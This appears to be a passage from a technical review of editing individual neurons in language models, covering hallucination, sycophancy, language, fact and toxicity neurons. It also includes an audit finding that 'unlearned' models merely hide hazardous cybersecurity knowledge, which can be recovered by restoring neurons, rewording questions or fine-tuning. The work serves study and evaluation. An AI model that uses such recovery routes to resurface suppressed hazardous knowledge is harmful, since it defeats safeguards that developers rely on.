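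This is reasonable evidence that the neurons affect compliance, but it has some weaknesses. Gao and colleagues compared their classifier with random neurons but report no such comparison for the scaling. The misleading-context measure is the benchmark's own accuracy score, so a model that had become worse at reading the prompt would also seem less compliant. The rise in compliance above m = 1 is stronger evidence, because damage to the model is a poor explanation for it. The choice of λ also took into account how well the model answered trivia questions with the H-Neurons suppressed, so the selection already included a test of the edit and was not purely predictive.

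Gao and colleagues wrote that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control a model effectively, because the model also has to stay helpful.

### A null result on factual accuracy

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, applied a similar method to six subjects: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and vulnerabilities in code. They trained a separate classifier for each subject in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random wrong answer above a random right one, where guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.783 when classifiers were tested on the subject they were trained on, and 0.563 when they were tested on other subjects.

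Some pairs of subjects did much better. In Mistral-7B, a classifier trained on law scored 0.873 on science. Others did worse than guessing. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, an Nvidia model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgement, so the activity that went with wrong answers on code went with right answers on moral judgement. An edit based on trivia questions could in principle make the model worse at some other subject.

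They then scaled the selected neurons by 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 3 in three of the models, testing each on 200 questions per subject that had not been used to choose the neurons. Zeroing the neurons chosen for a subject raised the rate of wrong answers in that subject by 0.0019 (p = 0.316), or about seven extra wrong answers in 3,600 questions. Tripling them lowered the rate by 0.0006. In other subjects, zeroing raised the rate by 0.0001 and tripling lowered it by 0.0042. No multiplier had a statistically significant effect, and every change was smaller than one percentage point.

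### Why the two studies disagree

The simplest explanation is that Gao and colleagues measured compliance while Vaddi and Vaddi measured wrong answers, a possibility Vaddi and Vaddi raise themselves. Many of their tasks ask the model to choose from a few options, such as the sentiment of a financial headline, and an error there may have little to do with compliance. They also had the model always produce its most likely next token, so an edit could shift the probabilities noticeably without changing any answer.

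The neurons also differed, because Vaddi and Vaddi did not divide a neuron's contribution by the size of the layer's output and chose the penalty by prediction alone. Their result is therefore not a failed replication of the compliance experiment, which nobody has repeated.

Vaddi and Vaddi favour redundancy as the explanation, meaning that many neurons contribute to hallucination and the classifier selects too few of them to make a difference. This explains the result at m = 0 well, because the other neurons could still produce hallucinations. It explains the result at m = 3 less well, because the other neurons do not remove the extra contribution from the selected ones. Later layers would have to absorb that contribution, or it would have to be too small to matter. Zeroing progressively larger sets of neurons would test this explanation, since redundancy predicts little effect at first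 and a marked one later.

The remaining possibility is that the neurons predict hallucination without causing it, a serious worry given how Gao and colleagues built their training set. They kept only questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, so no question has both right and wrong answers. The questions it always got wrong presumably involve more obscure people and places. A neuron that responds to unfamiliar names would then predict false answers very well, but zeroing it would not give the model the missing fact. Comparing right and wrong answers to the *same* question would remove the difference in obscurity, but the data would be noisier.

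When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the sparsity penalty also tends to make a classifier keep one and drop the rest, and the one it keeps may not be the most influential on the output. Vaddi and Vaddi retrained each classifier with five random seeds and found an average overlap of 0.467 between the selected sets (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one set). Two sets of 100 neurons with that overlap share only about 64. A classifier can predict equally well with either set, but editing one set changes some neurons that editing the other would not.

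The null result makes it unsafe to assume that neurons that predict a behaviour well are good targets for changing it, at least for factual errors. It is much weaker evidence about compliance, where the measured effects are larger but lack a random-neuron control.

### How active a neuron is and how much it contributes

A study of 23 models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters gives more evidence on this gap. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, distinguish a neuron's activity during a behaviour from its contribution to what the layer adds to the stream. If y is the layer's whole update, neuron i's share of it is

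sᵢ = (aᵢwᵢ · y) / ‖y‖²

The shares of all the neurons in a layer add up to 1. A neuron can be highly active and still have a share near zero if its output vector is short or points at a right angle to the update. Another may rarely fire but have a large share when it does. Multiplying its activation would change a few outputs a lot and leave most unchanged, and an average over many prompts could easily hide those large changes.

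The share also has a sign. Suppose the layer's update is (10, 0) and three of its neurons each contribute a vector of length 3.

| Contribution | Signed share | Relative size | Layer's update after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 | (7, 0) |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 0.3 | (10, −3) |
| (−3, 0) | −0.3 | 0.3 | (13, 0) |

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used the relative size, which is essentially the score in the H-Neurons study. This measure does not distinguish these three neurons, so all of them could end up in the same selected set. Doubling both the neurons that contribute (3, 0) and (−3, 0) would change nothing, because the two changes cancel. Selecting neurons without regard to sign and then applying one multiplier to the whole set could therefore produce a weak result even when the individual neurons have strong effects.

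Wang and colleagues used a sparse classifier to select neurons for repetition, in which a model gets stuck in a loop, and sycophancy, in which it agrees with a user's mistaken belief. They found 20 to 61 neurons per model for repetition and 42 to 101 for sycophancy.

The repetition experiment used multipliers of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. All 23 models repeated more at a multiplier of 3 than at −1, but the average difference in repetition rate was only 0.029 and the median 0.019. The largest differences, about 0.07, were in the two versions of Gemma-2-2B. In 15 models the rate never fell as the multiplier rose, and in most of the others it levelled off or dipped slightly at the highest multipliers. The unedited models already had an average rate of 0.87, which left little room for an increase. The median change in perplexity between multipliers of −1 and 3 was 0.24, so a general loss of fluency is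 unlikely to explain the pattern in most models. The effect is impressively consistent across models, but one this small would be of little practical use.

The only result reported for sycophancy is a local gain, the change in the log-odds of the behaviour per unit of m. This gain averaged 0.062, compared with 0.093 for repetition. For a model that is sycophantic half the time, a gain of 0.062 raises the rate of sycophancy by about 1.5 percentage points per unit of m. Gemma-3-4B had a gain of 0.307, while two Qwen models had gains very slightly below zero.

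Wang and colleagues also computed how well each model's selected neurons separate repetitive text from ordinary text. Qwen3.5-27B scored 11.3 and Gemma-2-2B-it scored 5.7, yet scaling the neurons had about seven times as much effect in the Gemma model (a gain of 0.233 against 0.032). Across all 23 models, separation and gain are almost uncorrelated (about 0.07). This compares models rather than neurons within one model, and the models differ in many other ways. Still, some correlation ought to appear if good separation were a reliable sign that neurons control the behaviour.

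When Wang and colleagues scored existing text, they scaled the neurons only at the tokens where the behaviour appeared, so those results do not apply directly to static edits.

### Controls for an edit

The first control is to apply the same multiplier to an equal number of random neurons. Vaddi and Vaddi did this and found changes of about 0.000 at every multiplier. Their selected neurons showed no effect either. If they had, this comparison would have shown that the effect depended on which neurons were edited, not just how many. Wang and colleagues list random directions among their controls, but they report scaling results only for the selected neurons.

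Equal numbers are not enough, because most neurons contribute very little at any given token. A selected set may do more than a random one simply because its neurons are larger. The quantity to match is the size of the change to the stream, which for a set of neurons in one layer is

‖(m − 1)(a₁w₁ + … + aₖwₖ)‖

averaged over tokens. If the selected neurons change the stream by 2.0 and the random ones by 0.1, a difference in behaviour says little about whether the selection found the right neurons. The remedy is to draw the random neurons from the same layers and from those with similar average contributions, then check that the combined change matches as well. Raising the multiplier on the small random neurons until the sizes match is less satisfactory, since it can push individual neurons far outside their normal range. Several random sets are better than one, because they show how much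 the result varies by chance.

The test prompts should not be used to select the neurons, and should preferably come from a different source. Gao and colleagues did this fairly well, choosing neurons on trivia questions and testing them mostly on other material, though their sycophancy test drew partly on the same trivia collection. If the experimenter also picks the best multiplier, they should use a separate set of prompts to pick it, because the best of five multipliers will look good partly by luck on the prompts used to choose it.

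Finally, testing several multipliers, such as m = 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, rather than just one shows whether the behaviour changes steadily with the neurons' contribution or jumps at one extreme, as it might if the edit had broken something. Supporting a claim about sign inversion requires comparing m = −1 with m = 0, because a difference between m = −1 and m = 3, such as the one for repetition, could come entirely from the range above zero. Recording the probability of each answer as well as the answer itself gives more information, because an edit that lowers the top answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves it the most likely answer.

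## Setting neurons to zero

Zeroing is the easiest of the four edits to apply because it needs no choice of multiplier. It works well only if the behaviour depends on the neuron, no other part of the model can compensate for its loss, and the neuron has few other functions. The behaviour survives the edit if another part compensates, and the edit also damages any other functions the neuron has. Zeroing also treats zero as a neutral activation value, which isn't always right.

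### Language neurons

Languages supplied some of the best early evidence for zeroing. In 2024 Tang and colleagues introduced LAPE, a score for finding neurons that specialise in one language. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, describe the method and apply it to 21 languages. It starts from how often a neuron activates on text in each language and divides these frequencies by their sum, which gives shares q₁ to qₖ that add up to 1. The score is the entropy of those shares:

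LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + … + qₖ ln qₖ)

A neuron that activates on 30% of Swedish tokens but only 1% of Hindi and Korean ones scores 0.28. One that activates equally often in all three scores 1.10, the highest possible score for three languages. Tang and colleagues zeroed low-scoring neurons to suppress a language, or set them to their average activations to encourage it.

*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B that covers neurons for cultures as well as languages. Zeroing the neurons for one language or culture raised perplexity mainly on text from that language or culture, while zeroing random neurons had a negligible effect.

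Language-specific neurons are less specific among related languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found 290 neurons that belong to both the Swedish and the Danish set, about three quarters of each. Zeroing the Swedish neurons would therefore also zero most of the Danish ones. Chinese, Hindi and Tibetan share very few neurons with languages in the Latin alphabet, so zeroing the neurons for one of these three should do less damage to a language such as German.

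Zeroing a language's neurons does not determine what the model writes instead. When Gurgurov and colleagues turned off the neurons for one widely used language after another, the model switched to the next most probable language each time. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), researchers deactivated 1,000 neurons that help Llama-3-8B move into its output language. The model then produced gibberish for many prompts. For some, it answered coherently in another language, often a related one, such as Chinese in reply to Japanese.

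To make the model reply in a particular language, Gurgurov and colleagues also had to add the target language's average activations, an edit closer to amplification. That alone made Llama-3.1-8B reply in the chosen language 43.3% of the time, and zeroing the source language's neurons as well raised the figure to 55.4%. In some runs they set the source neurons to a small negative value instead of zero, which no single multiplier can do because the neurons' activations vary from token to token.

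### Replies in the wrong language

Making a model worse at Swedish is a fairly easy test to pass, because many kinds of damage would do it. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) used zeroing to make a model better at replying in the right language. Llama-3-8B often replies in English to prompts in other languages. Across 14 languages, only 35.73% of the lines it wrote were in the right one.

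Nie and colleagues looked at the token just before each switch into the wrong language. They scored a neuron by how much its contribution raised the log probability of the first wrong token:

importance = log p(token, with the neuron's contribution) − log p(token, without it)

Both probabilities come from comparing the stream at the neuron's own layer directly with the vocabulary, so the score leaves out the effects of later layers. This would be a serious weakness for early neurons, but it matters less here because the important neurons were concentrated in the final layers.

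They then tried three ways of choosing 100 neurons for each language, and zeroed them while the model wrote its replies.

| Neurons zeroed | Lines in the right language |
|---|---|
| none | 35.73% |
| the 100 most often among the important ones | 35.75% |
| the 100 with the highest total importance | 67.08% |
| the 100 whose importance fell most after multilingual training | 77.75% |

The last method compares Llama-3-8B with a version that was trained further on many languages. Neurons that matter to the errors only in the original model are probably specific to those errors, while neurons that matter in both models may have a more general function.

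The first method serves as a control because it also removed 100 neurons per language. It brought no improvement, so the improvement depends on which neurons are removed. A neuron can appear often on the list of important neurons while contributing little each time, which may be why frequency was a poor guide.

The side effects were small. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9%. Chance is 33.3%, so the model lost about a ninth of its margin over guessing. Accuracy at judging sentiment fell from 98.4% to 98.2%. The edited model's replies were slightly easier for a second model to predict than the original's, which suggests they were at least as fluent. Zeroing neurons chosen on one set of prompts also raised accuracy on another, from 39.9% to 74.25%.

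Zeroing works best in cases like this, probably because the model could already answer in the right language. Some neurons in the late layers made English more likely, and zeroing them allowed the model to answer in the right language instead. Zeroing can remove this kind of interference, but it can't add an ability the model lacks.

The best selection method needs a retrained model that already gets about 98% of lines right, and anyone who has that model could use it instead. Nie and colleagues describe their edit as on a par with retraining for most languages, which is generous when the edit reaches 77.75% and retraining about 98%. Results also varied by language, with Arabic rising from 33% to 85% but Korean only from 24% to 40%. The accuracy figures in the table leave out English, but a static edit would also apply to English prompts, where neurons that promote English words are presumably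 useful.

### Facts that depend on many neurons

Zeroing is much less effective on facts. In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap, writing for Anthropic, reported that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, for 15 of the 18 facts tested, removing the fact meant changing between 44 and 273 neurons. The probability of the right answer fell gradually as more neurons were changed.

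That fits the older work on knowledge neurons in BERT, where zeroing a few neurons lowered the probability of the correct word by about 29% on average in the published version of the paper. A drop of that size often leaves the model's top answer unchanged. The BERT result also supports redundancy as an explanation for null results such as Vaddi and Vaddi's on hallucination, though facts and hallucinations may well be organised differently.

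The neurons that support a fact usually represent concepts related to it. When the researchers intervened on the neurons supporting the fact that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. Enough related information survived to produce a plausible wrong answer, which is worse than "I don't know" for someone trying to remove a fact. The researchers suggest that some hallucinations may arise in the same way, when a model fills a gap with something similar.

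Side effects are hard to avoid with sets of this size. One concept can serve unrelated facts, so zeroing the "John" neuron to weaken what a model knows about John the Ripper would also weaken its answer about who wrote the fourth Gospel. This can happen even though Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in only about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Other neurons have a second role that seldom appears, and a short test could easily miss damage to it. Tigges and colleagues, for example, describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally deals with tornadoes. Removing units can also remove some of a model's safety behaviour, so the tests should cover that too.

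Changing a larger model's behaviour may require zeroing more neurons. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The share fell with model size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. If the number of neurons used for a fact also grows with model size, zeroing 100 neurons will have less effect in a large model than in a small one.

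### Self-repair

Later parts of a model can also change their output in a way that makes up for a missing neuron. Researchers call this self-repair, and it can be measured:

self-repair = the neuron's direct contribution to a score − the actual fall in the score when it is zeroed

If a neuron adds 2.0 to the score of the right answer but zeroing it lowers the score by only 0.5, later components have compensated for the other 1.5.

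Ordinary redundancy can also leave the answer unchanged when a neuron is zeroed, without anything compensating for the loss. If the right answer leads by 5.0 and the neuron supplies 2.0 of that, zeroing the neuron cuts the lead to 3.0 and the answer stays the same. This case differs from compensation in the scores but not in the answers, which is another reason to record both.

Depletion neurons in later layers can produce self-repair without a dedicated backup. Suppose the residual stream contains 5 units of some direction and later neurons remove 60% of it, leaving 2. If we zero an early neuron that supplied 2 of the 5 units, the later neurons remove 60% of the remaining 3, leaving 1.2. The final amount falls by 0.8 instead of 2 because there was less to remove.

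Normalisation has a weaker effect of the same kind, which is close to nothing for a single neuron of ordinary size.

A true backup neuron, which is inactive until another component is removed, is the hardest case to predict. Its activation is near zero in the unedited model, so a selection method based on activity won't pick it, and zeroing it alone will have little effect. Its role would show only if it were zeroed together with the neuron it replaces, and a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons has far too many pairs to try.

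Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, provide some indirect evidence that models can tolerate damage. They zeroed random weights in whole matrices and checked the output for clinical symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. In models with about 1 billion parameters, damage to feed-forward layers produced at least one symptom in 59.4% of responses. In a 7-billion-parameter model, damage to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and damage to pairs of components produced very few. Zeroing a quarter of the gate weights across several layers at once made the model repeat itself in 41% of responses.

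The larger model could evidently tolerate some damage, until the damage spread too far. It is unclear whether this tolerance came from redundancy or self-repair, because the symptoms describe only the final text. The test also assessed whether the language was fluent and sensible, so a model could forget many facts without showing signs of aphasia.

### Super weights

Zeroing a single weight can wreck a model. Researchers at Apple call a weight like this a super weight. In one experiment on OLMo-1B, a small open model, zeroing one weight in an early feed-forward layer raised perplexity from 17.4 to 2,884. Given "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in", the damaged model continued "the ocean. The ocean. The ocean."

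The weight is in the down projection, so it is one entry in one neuron's output vector. Zeroing that neuron would remove the weight along with the rest of the vector. Nearly everything the model does depends on this neuron, so it fails the requirement of having few other functions.

Super weights typically write one enormous value into the stream, and later layers depend on it. Because the value is so large, methods that rank neurons by slope and curvature could miss these weights. Suppose a neuron adds (0, 1000m) to a stream that otherwise holds (10, 0). After normalisation, the neuron's share is 0.99995 at m = 1 and still 0.9998 at m = 0.5, but 0 at m = 0. Small changes to m around 1 barely affect this share, so a local estimate may wrongly predict that zeroing the neuron will have little effect. For the same reason, a test at m = 0.5 may show little harm even when zeroing would be disastrous.

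The OLMo experimenter then tried to repair the model without restoring the weight by hand. The missing weight had connected one neuron to one position in the residual stream. The experimenter trained a small correction to all the weights from that layer's neurons to that position, using the original model's outputs as the target. After 400 steps, perplexity had fallen to 25.2, and the training had reversed about 93% of the increase in loss.

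The correction looked quite different from the original weights. It was spread over tens of entries, and keeping only the 16 largest made the model noticeably worse. So other neurons could make up for most of the missing weight's effect, but only after training, since self-repair alone had made up for far less.

Such a case is rare, and measuring perplexity on ordinary text after every edit would reveal it immediately. A comparison with random neurons would not reveal it, because a random set is very unlikely to include a super weight.

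### Zero and the average

Zero is a natural value for a neuron that is off most of the time. For a neuron that is always on, zero may be far outside anything that later layers received in training. Write the activation as its average μ plus a deviation d that changes from token to token. The neuron's contribution is then

a × w = μw + dw

A neuron's activation is the sum of its mean, μ, and a deviation from μ that varies by token. The mean is the same at every token, so it carries no information about the text, and later layers have probably adjusted to it as a constant. Zeroing the neuron removes both the mean and the deviation. Mean replacement (or mean ablation) sets the activation to μ at every token, which removes only the deviation.

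Zeroing a neuron can change the stream much more than replacing its activation with the mean. If the activation averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average squared change is 4.25‖w‖² for zeroing and 0.25‖w‖² for mean replacement, a ratio of 17. Most of the damage from zeroing such a neuron could come from removing its average activation and be unrelated to what the neuron detects. If the average is close to zero, the two edits are nearly the same.

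The average is not perfectly neutral either. It depends on the texts used to compute it, and a neuron that is usually at 0 and occasionally at 10 may never take its average value of 0.5.

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared setting units to zero with setting them to an average value in seven models. Their units are single positions in the residual stream, which many neurons write to, so the results apply only loosely to neurons. For each of 67 grammatical constructions, they picked the 1% of positions that responded most differently to correct and incorrect sentences. They then made each edit and measured how often the model still preferred the correct sentence.

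Across the constructions, the accuracy drops from the two edits had a rounded correlation of at least 0.99 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral. The correlation was 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2.

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear that the two edits have similar effects. Kryvosheieva and colleagues computed one average over all positions in all layers and used it for every unit. In the five models with high correlations, that average was around 0.0001 or smaller, so setting units to it was practically the same as setting them to zero, and the results could hardly have differed. In GPT-2, the average was often clearly different from zero, and the results diverged. The experiment didn't test setting each unit to its own average.

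The choice of replacement value also changed how specific the edits appeared. Averaged over the seven models, zeroing lowered accuracy by 7.61 points for the selected positions and by 1.68 for random ones. With the shared average, the drops were 7.88 and 5.82. The gap between the two, which is the evidence that the selected positions matter more than random ones, shrank from about 5.9 points to 2.1.

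A fixed multiplier can't replace a neuron's activation a with its mean μ, because the multiplier would have to be μ/a, which changes with a. A static version of mean replacement has to add the constant vector μw to the layer's output as a bias, where w is the neuron's column of the down projection, and then set that column to zero. Llama models have no bias there, so adding one means changing the model's code as well as its weights. Scaling down also can't keep the neuron's constant part while reducing the rest, because it shrinks both parts equally.

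### Removed or hidden knowledge

Zeroing a neuron erases its output vector from the model file, but the knowledge may remain even if the model no longer gives the answer, because other neurons may still hold enough of it.

The best evidence on this problem comes from public models that other people had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Shone and Dunlap audited these models in the second part of their November 2026 work and concluded that most of the methods tested seem to hide the knowledge. The usual check is a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, which the model answers with a letter. Some of the models scored near 25%, no better than guessing.

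Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the full text of each answer. According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. In a few models, restoring dozens of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

The named methods include gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the text it should forget, as well as NPO, SimNPO, TAR, K-FADE and CUT. All of these methods make a model forget through training, not by zeroing chosen neurons. With the first four, the right answer seemed to form in the middle layers and then be outweighed near the final layer. Neurons that were already active on all text had become 3 to 50 times as active, and several hundred times with TAR. This is close to the opposite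 of zeroing, because the training added interference and left the neurons that held the answer largely unchanged.

The audit therefore doesn't directly test zeroing, which does remove something. But zeroing could lead to the same mistake. If a fact depends on 200 neurons and an edit zeroes 60 of them, the answer may drop to second place while the other 140 still support it. An edit to late neurons, like the one that stopped replies in the wrong language, could block an answer that earlier layers still produce. Pruning whole experts raises the same problem on a larger scale.

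Two easy ways to check whether a model has forgotten information are to rank the answers by probability and to change the questions. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which models that seemed, on standard tests, to have forgotten information gave different results when the researchers reworded the questions and used strategic prompts.

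Retraining is a harder test of whether a model has lost knowledge. In 2024 Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then asked about other facts that could not be worked out from those. Accuracy returned to 88% of its original level, though a model that had lost the other facts would have had no way to answer. The same test would work on a zeroed model, as long as the retraining examples didn't contain the answers. The OLMo repair lacked that safeguard because it trained the damaged model on the original model's outputs, so we can't use its recovery to measure how much knowledge had survived the damage.

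## Scaling neurons down

A multiplier between 0 and 1 suits a neuron that is also useful for other behaviour, or one that the selection method may have picked by mistake. The best multiplier is 1 − G/H under the second-order estimate. If only half of the selected neurons contribute to the unwanted behaviour, their average G is half as large, and a best multiplier that would have been 0 becomes 0.5.

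By the same estimate, reducing many neurons slightly is better than zeroing fewer. If all the neurons contribute equally to the behaviour, halving 4,000 weakens it as much as zeroing 2,000, to first order. Halving a neuron does a quarter of the damage of zeroing it, so halving the 4,000 does half as much damage in total. In practice the extra neurons rank lower and contribute less to the behaviour, so the advantage should be smaller.

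### Toxicity neurons in *Whispering Experts*

The best comparison of the options is in *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues at Apple, 2024), which tests three ways of turning down the same toxicity neurons. The "experts" in the title are neurons, not the expert blocks of a mixture-of-experts model.

They gave each model 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic online comments and recorded every neuron's highest value on each comment. A neuron's AUROC is then the chance that a random toxic comment gets a higher value than a random non-toxic one. They used this score in three edits:

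- **Zeroing:** set the k neurons with the highest AUROC to zero.
- **Constant factor:** multiply those k neurons by the same number, such as 0.5.
- **AURA:** give every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 its own multiplier.

AURA's multiplier should be 1 for a neuron that separates the comments no better than chance (AUROC 0.5) and 0 for one that separates them perfectly (AUROC 1). Subtracting 0.5 from the AUROC and doubling the result gives a number that runs from 0 to 1, and subtracting that from 1 gives the multiplier:

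m = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5) = 2(1 − AUROC)

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.6 keeps 0.8 of its value, one with 0.75 keeps 0.5, and one with 0.95 keeps 0.1. In most of the models, the lowest multiplier was between 0.2 and 0.3, so AURA did not completely silence any neuron.

AURA's formula limits the effect of selection errors. With 500 comments in one class and 2,000 in the other, the AUROC of a neuron unrelated to toxicity has a standard deviation of about 0.014 around 0.5. About half of these neurons will score above 0.5 by chance, but one that scores 0.51 keeps 98% of its value, whereas zeroing the same set would remove them all. However, the multiplier depends only on how well a neuron predicts toxicity, and a neuron that merely detects insults in the prompt may score as highly as one that produces them.

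### Results for the three edits

To measure toxicity, Suau and colleagues had each model continue each of 5,000 prompts 25 times, then calculated the share of prompts for which a classifier judged at least one continuation toxic. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering tests. The table shows the results for MPT-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

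| Edit | Toxicity | Perplexity | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 5.98 | 47.9% |
| zeroing, best k | 0.290 | 6.04 | 48.2% |
| constant factor, best k and best factor | about 0.145 | 6.90 | not reported |
| AURA | 0.187 | 6.32 | 46.6% |

Both kinds of scaling reduced toxicity far more than zeroing. Zeroing more than about 2,000 neurons raised perplexity and began to raise toxicity too, while scaling by 0.5 still worked well on about 4,000. The choice of neurons mattered, since halving random ones raised perplexity and left toxicity almost unchanged.

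The constant factor reduced toxicity more than AURA but also raised perplexity more, so neither is clearly better. AURA's main advantage is that it needs no tuning. Zhang and colleagues list the search for a good factor as a practical drawback of scaling, and here the search covered k as well. When Suau and colleagues zeroed every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5, or scaled all of them by the best constant factor, perplexity rose above 1,000.

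The other six models gave mixed results. Each cell shows the unedited model, then zeroing, then AURA.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | Task score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.382 / 0.348 / 0.289 | 29.07 / 28.90 / 28.11 | 38.9 / 38.8 / 38.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 / 0.346 / 0.180 | 9.00 / 8.99 / 9.52 | 50.4 / 50.7 / 48.0 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 / 0.389 / 0.243 | 7.39 / 7.38 / 7.63 | 57.1 / 56.8 / 56.9 |
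| MPT-30B | 0.392 / 0.341 / 0.240 | 5.72 / 5.78 / 5.98 | 55.2 / 54.6 / 54.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.379 / 0.131 / 0.218 | 5.98 / 7.92 / 7.96 | 52.9 / 48.9 / 53.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 / 0.103 / 0.173 | 6.24 / 6.78 / 6.96 | 57.3 / 56.9 / 57.2 |

AURA reduced toxicity more than zeroing did in the first four models, but less in Llama-2 and Mistral. In Mistral, the best constant factor was 0, which is the same as zeroing. In Llama-2, however, zeroing lowered task accuracy by 4 points, while AURA did not lower it. Llama-2 and Mistral are the only two of the seven models with gated SwiGLU neurons, which most current models use. The evidence that scaling down beats zeroing is therefore weakest for the models people are most likely to edit today.

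AURA also does some damage that the averages don't show. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it cut Falcon-7B's accuracy from 38.2% to 22.7%. Some of the lost answers were correct but too wordy for the automatic marking, and after allowing for this, the drop was about 9 points instead of 15.5. Human judges compared continuations from all seven models with and without AURA. They found AURA's version less toxic in 35% of cases and more toxic in 14%, but also less coherent in 32% and more coherent in 14%. For Llama-2, they found the original more coherent in 50% of cases and AURA's version more coherent in 7%.

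### What AURA does to a gated neuron

AURA is a static edit, but it multiplies rows of weights before the activation function, so a factor of 0.5 does not generally halve a neuron's contribution. In Llama-2 and Mistral, Suau and colleagues treated a neuron's gate weights and up weights as separate "neurons", each with its own AUROC. If both scored 0.75, AURA would halve both. At a token where g = 2, halving the gate weights leaves 42% of the gate value, and halving the up weights halves the product again, so the neuron keeps 21% of its contribution. This may be one reason AURA raised perplexity most in these two models.

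The sign symmetry of gated neurons causes another problem, because negating a neuron's up weights and output vector can change its AUROC. If the up value is strongly negative on toxic comments, its highest value on those comments may be low, so AURA does not scale down the up weights, though it would if the neuron were in its negated form. Scoring the magnitude of the up value, or the neuron's whole contribution, would avoid this.

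They also scored the rows of the down projection. Each row combines every neuron in the layer into one dimension of the residual stream, so scaling a row changes every neuron's contribution to that dimension rather than editing one neuron.

### Selective Synaptic Dampening

A year earlier, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, had applied a similar idea to single weights. They wanted image classifiers to forget some of their training data without retraining. For each weight they computed its importance F, the average squared gradient of the log probability that the model gives to the right label. They did this once for the data to be forgotten and once for all the training data, and took the ratio

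R = F(forget) / F(all)

The method changes a weight only if R is above a threshold t, and then multiplies it by

m = min(λ / R, 1)

where λ sets the strength. With λ = 1, a weight that matters 20 times as much to the forgotten data keeps 5% of its value, and one that matters 100 times as much keeps 1%. Foster and colleagues argued that zeroing is too crude because it treats a weight just over the threshold like one far above it.

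With the paper's settings, the method is close to zeroing in practice. A selected weight always has R > t, so its multiplier is below λ/t. Most of the paper's experiments on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, used λ = 1 and t = 10, so every selected weight lost more than 90% of its value. The face recognition experiments used λ = 0.1 and t = 50, which removes more than 99.8%. The main results compare the method with other unlearning methods, not with zeroing the same weights.

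Changing 1.7% of ResNet-18's weights to make it forget rockets, one of 100 classes, reduced its accuracy on rockets from 80.9% to 0 and on the other classes only from 76.3% to 74.5%. A test that predicts whether an image was in the training data flagged 93.4% of the rocket images before the edit and 2.2% after it, close to the 1.0% for a model trained without rockets.

But the results came from one trained model per task. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) trained 75 copies of ResNet-18 that differed only in their random seeds and applied the method to each. With the original code, the standard deviation of accuracy on the retained classes was roughly 11 points across the copies.

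Lanyon and colleagues also found an error in that code, which averaged the gradients over a batch of images before squaring them. If a weight's gradients are 1 and −1 for two images, the average of the squares is 1, but the square of the average is 0. They corrected the error and kept the old threshold. The table gives approximate standard deviations between copies, in percentage points.

| Task | Code | Retained classes | Forgotten class |
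|---|---|---|---|
| forget a whole class | original | 11 | 0.3 |
| forget a whole class | corrected | 10 | 21 |
| forget part of a class | original | 5 | 2.5 |
| forget part of a class | corrected | 0.8 | 17 |

The corrected version did less unpredictable damage, especially when forgetting part of a class, but forgot much less reliably. Images of a single class probably pull a weight in the same direction more often than images of mixed classes do, so the faulty averaging would have shrunk F(all) more than F(forget) and inflated the ratio R. A threshold tuned on inflated ratios would select too few weights after the correction, so retuning it might restore much of the forgetting.

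A variant from *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024) needs no labels and did better in this test. It measures a weight's importance by how strongly the weight affects the size of the model's output. With the corrected code, this variant forgot whole classes consistently across the copies, and accuracy on the retained classes varied by only about 0.2 points. But when it was used to forget part of a class, accuracy on that part varied by 6.6 points.

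### Dampening only within a range

A neuron that serves several concepts may take different values for each. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, used this to make scaling more selective. For each concept they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a unit's activation a, and edited the unit only when

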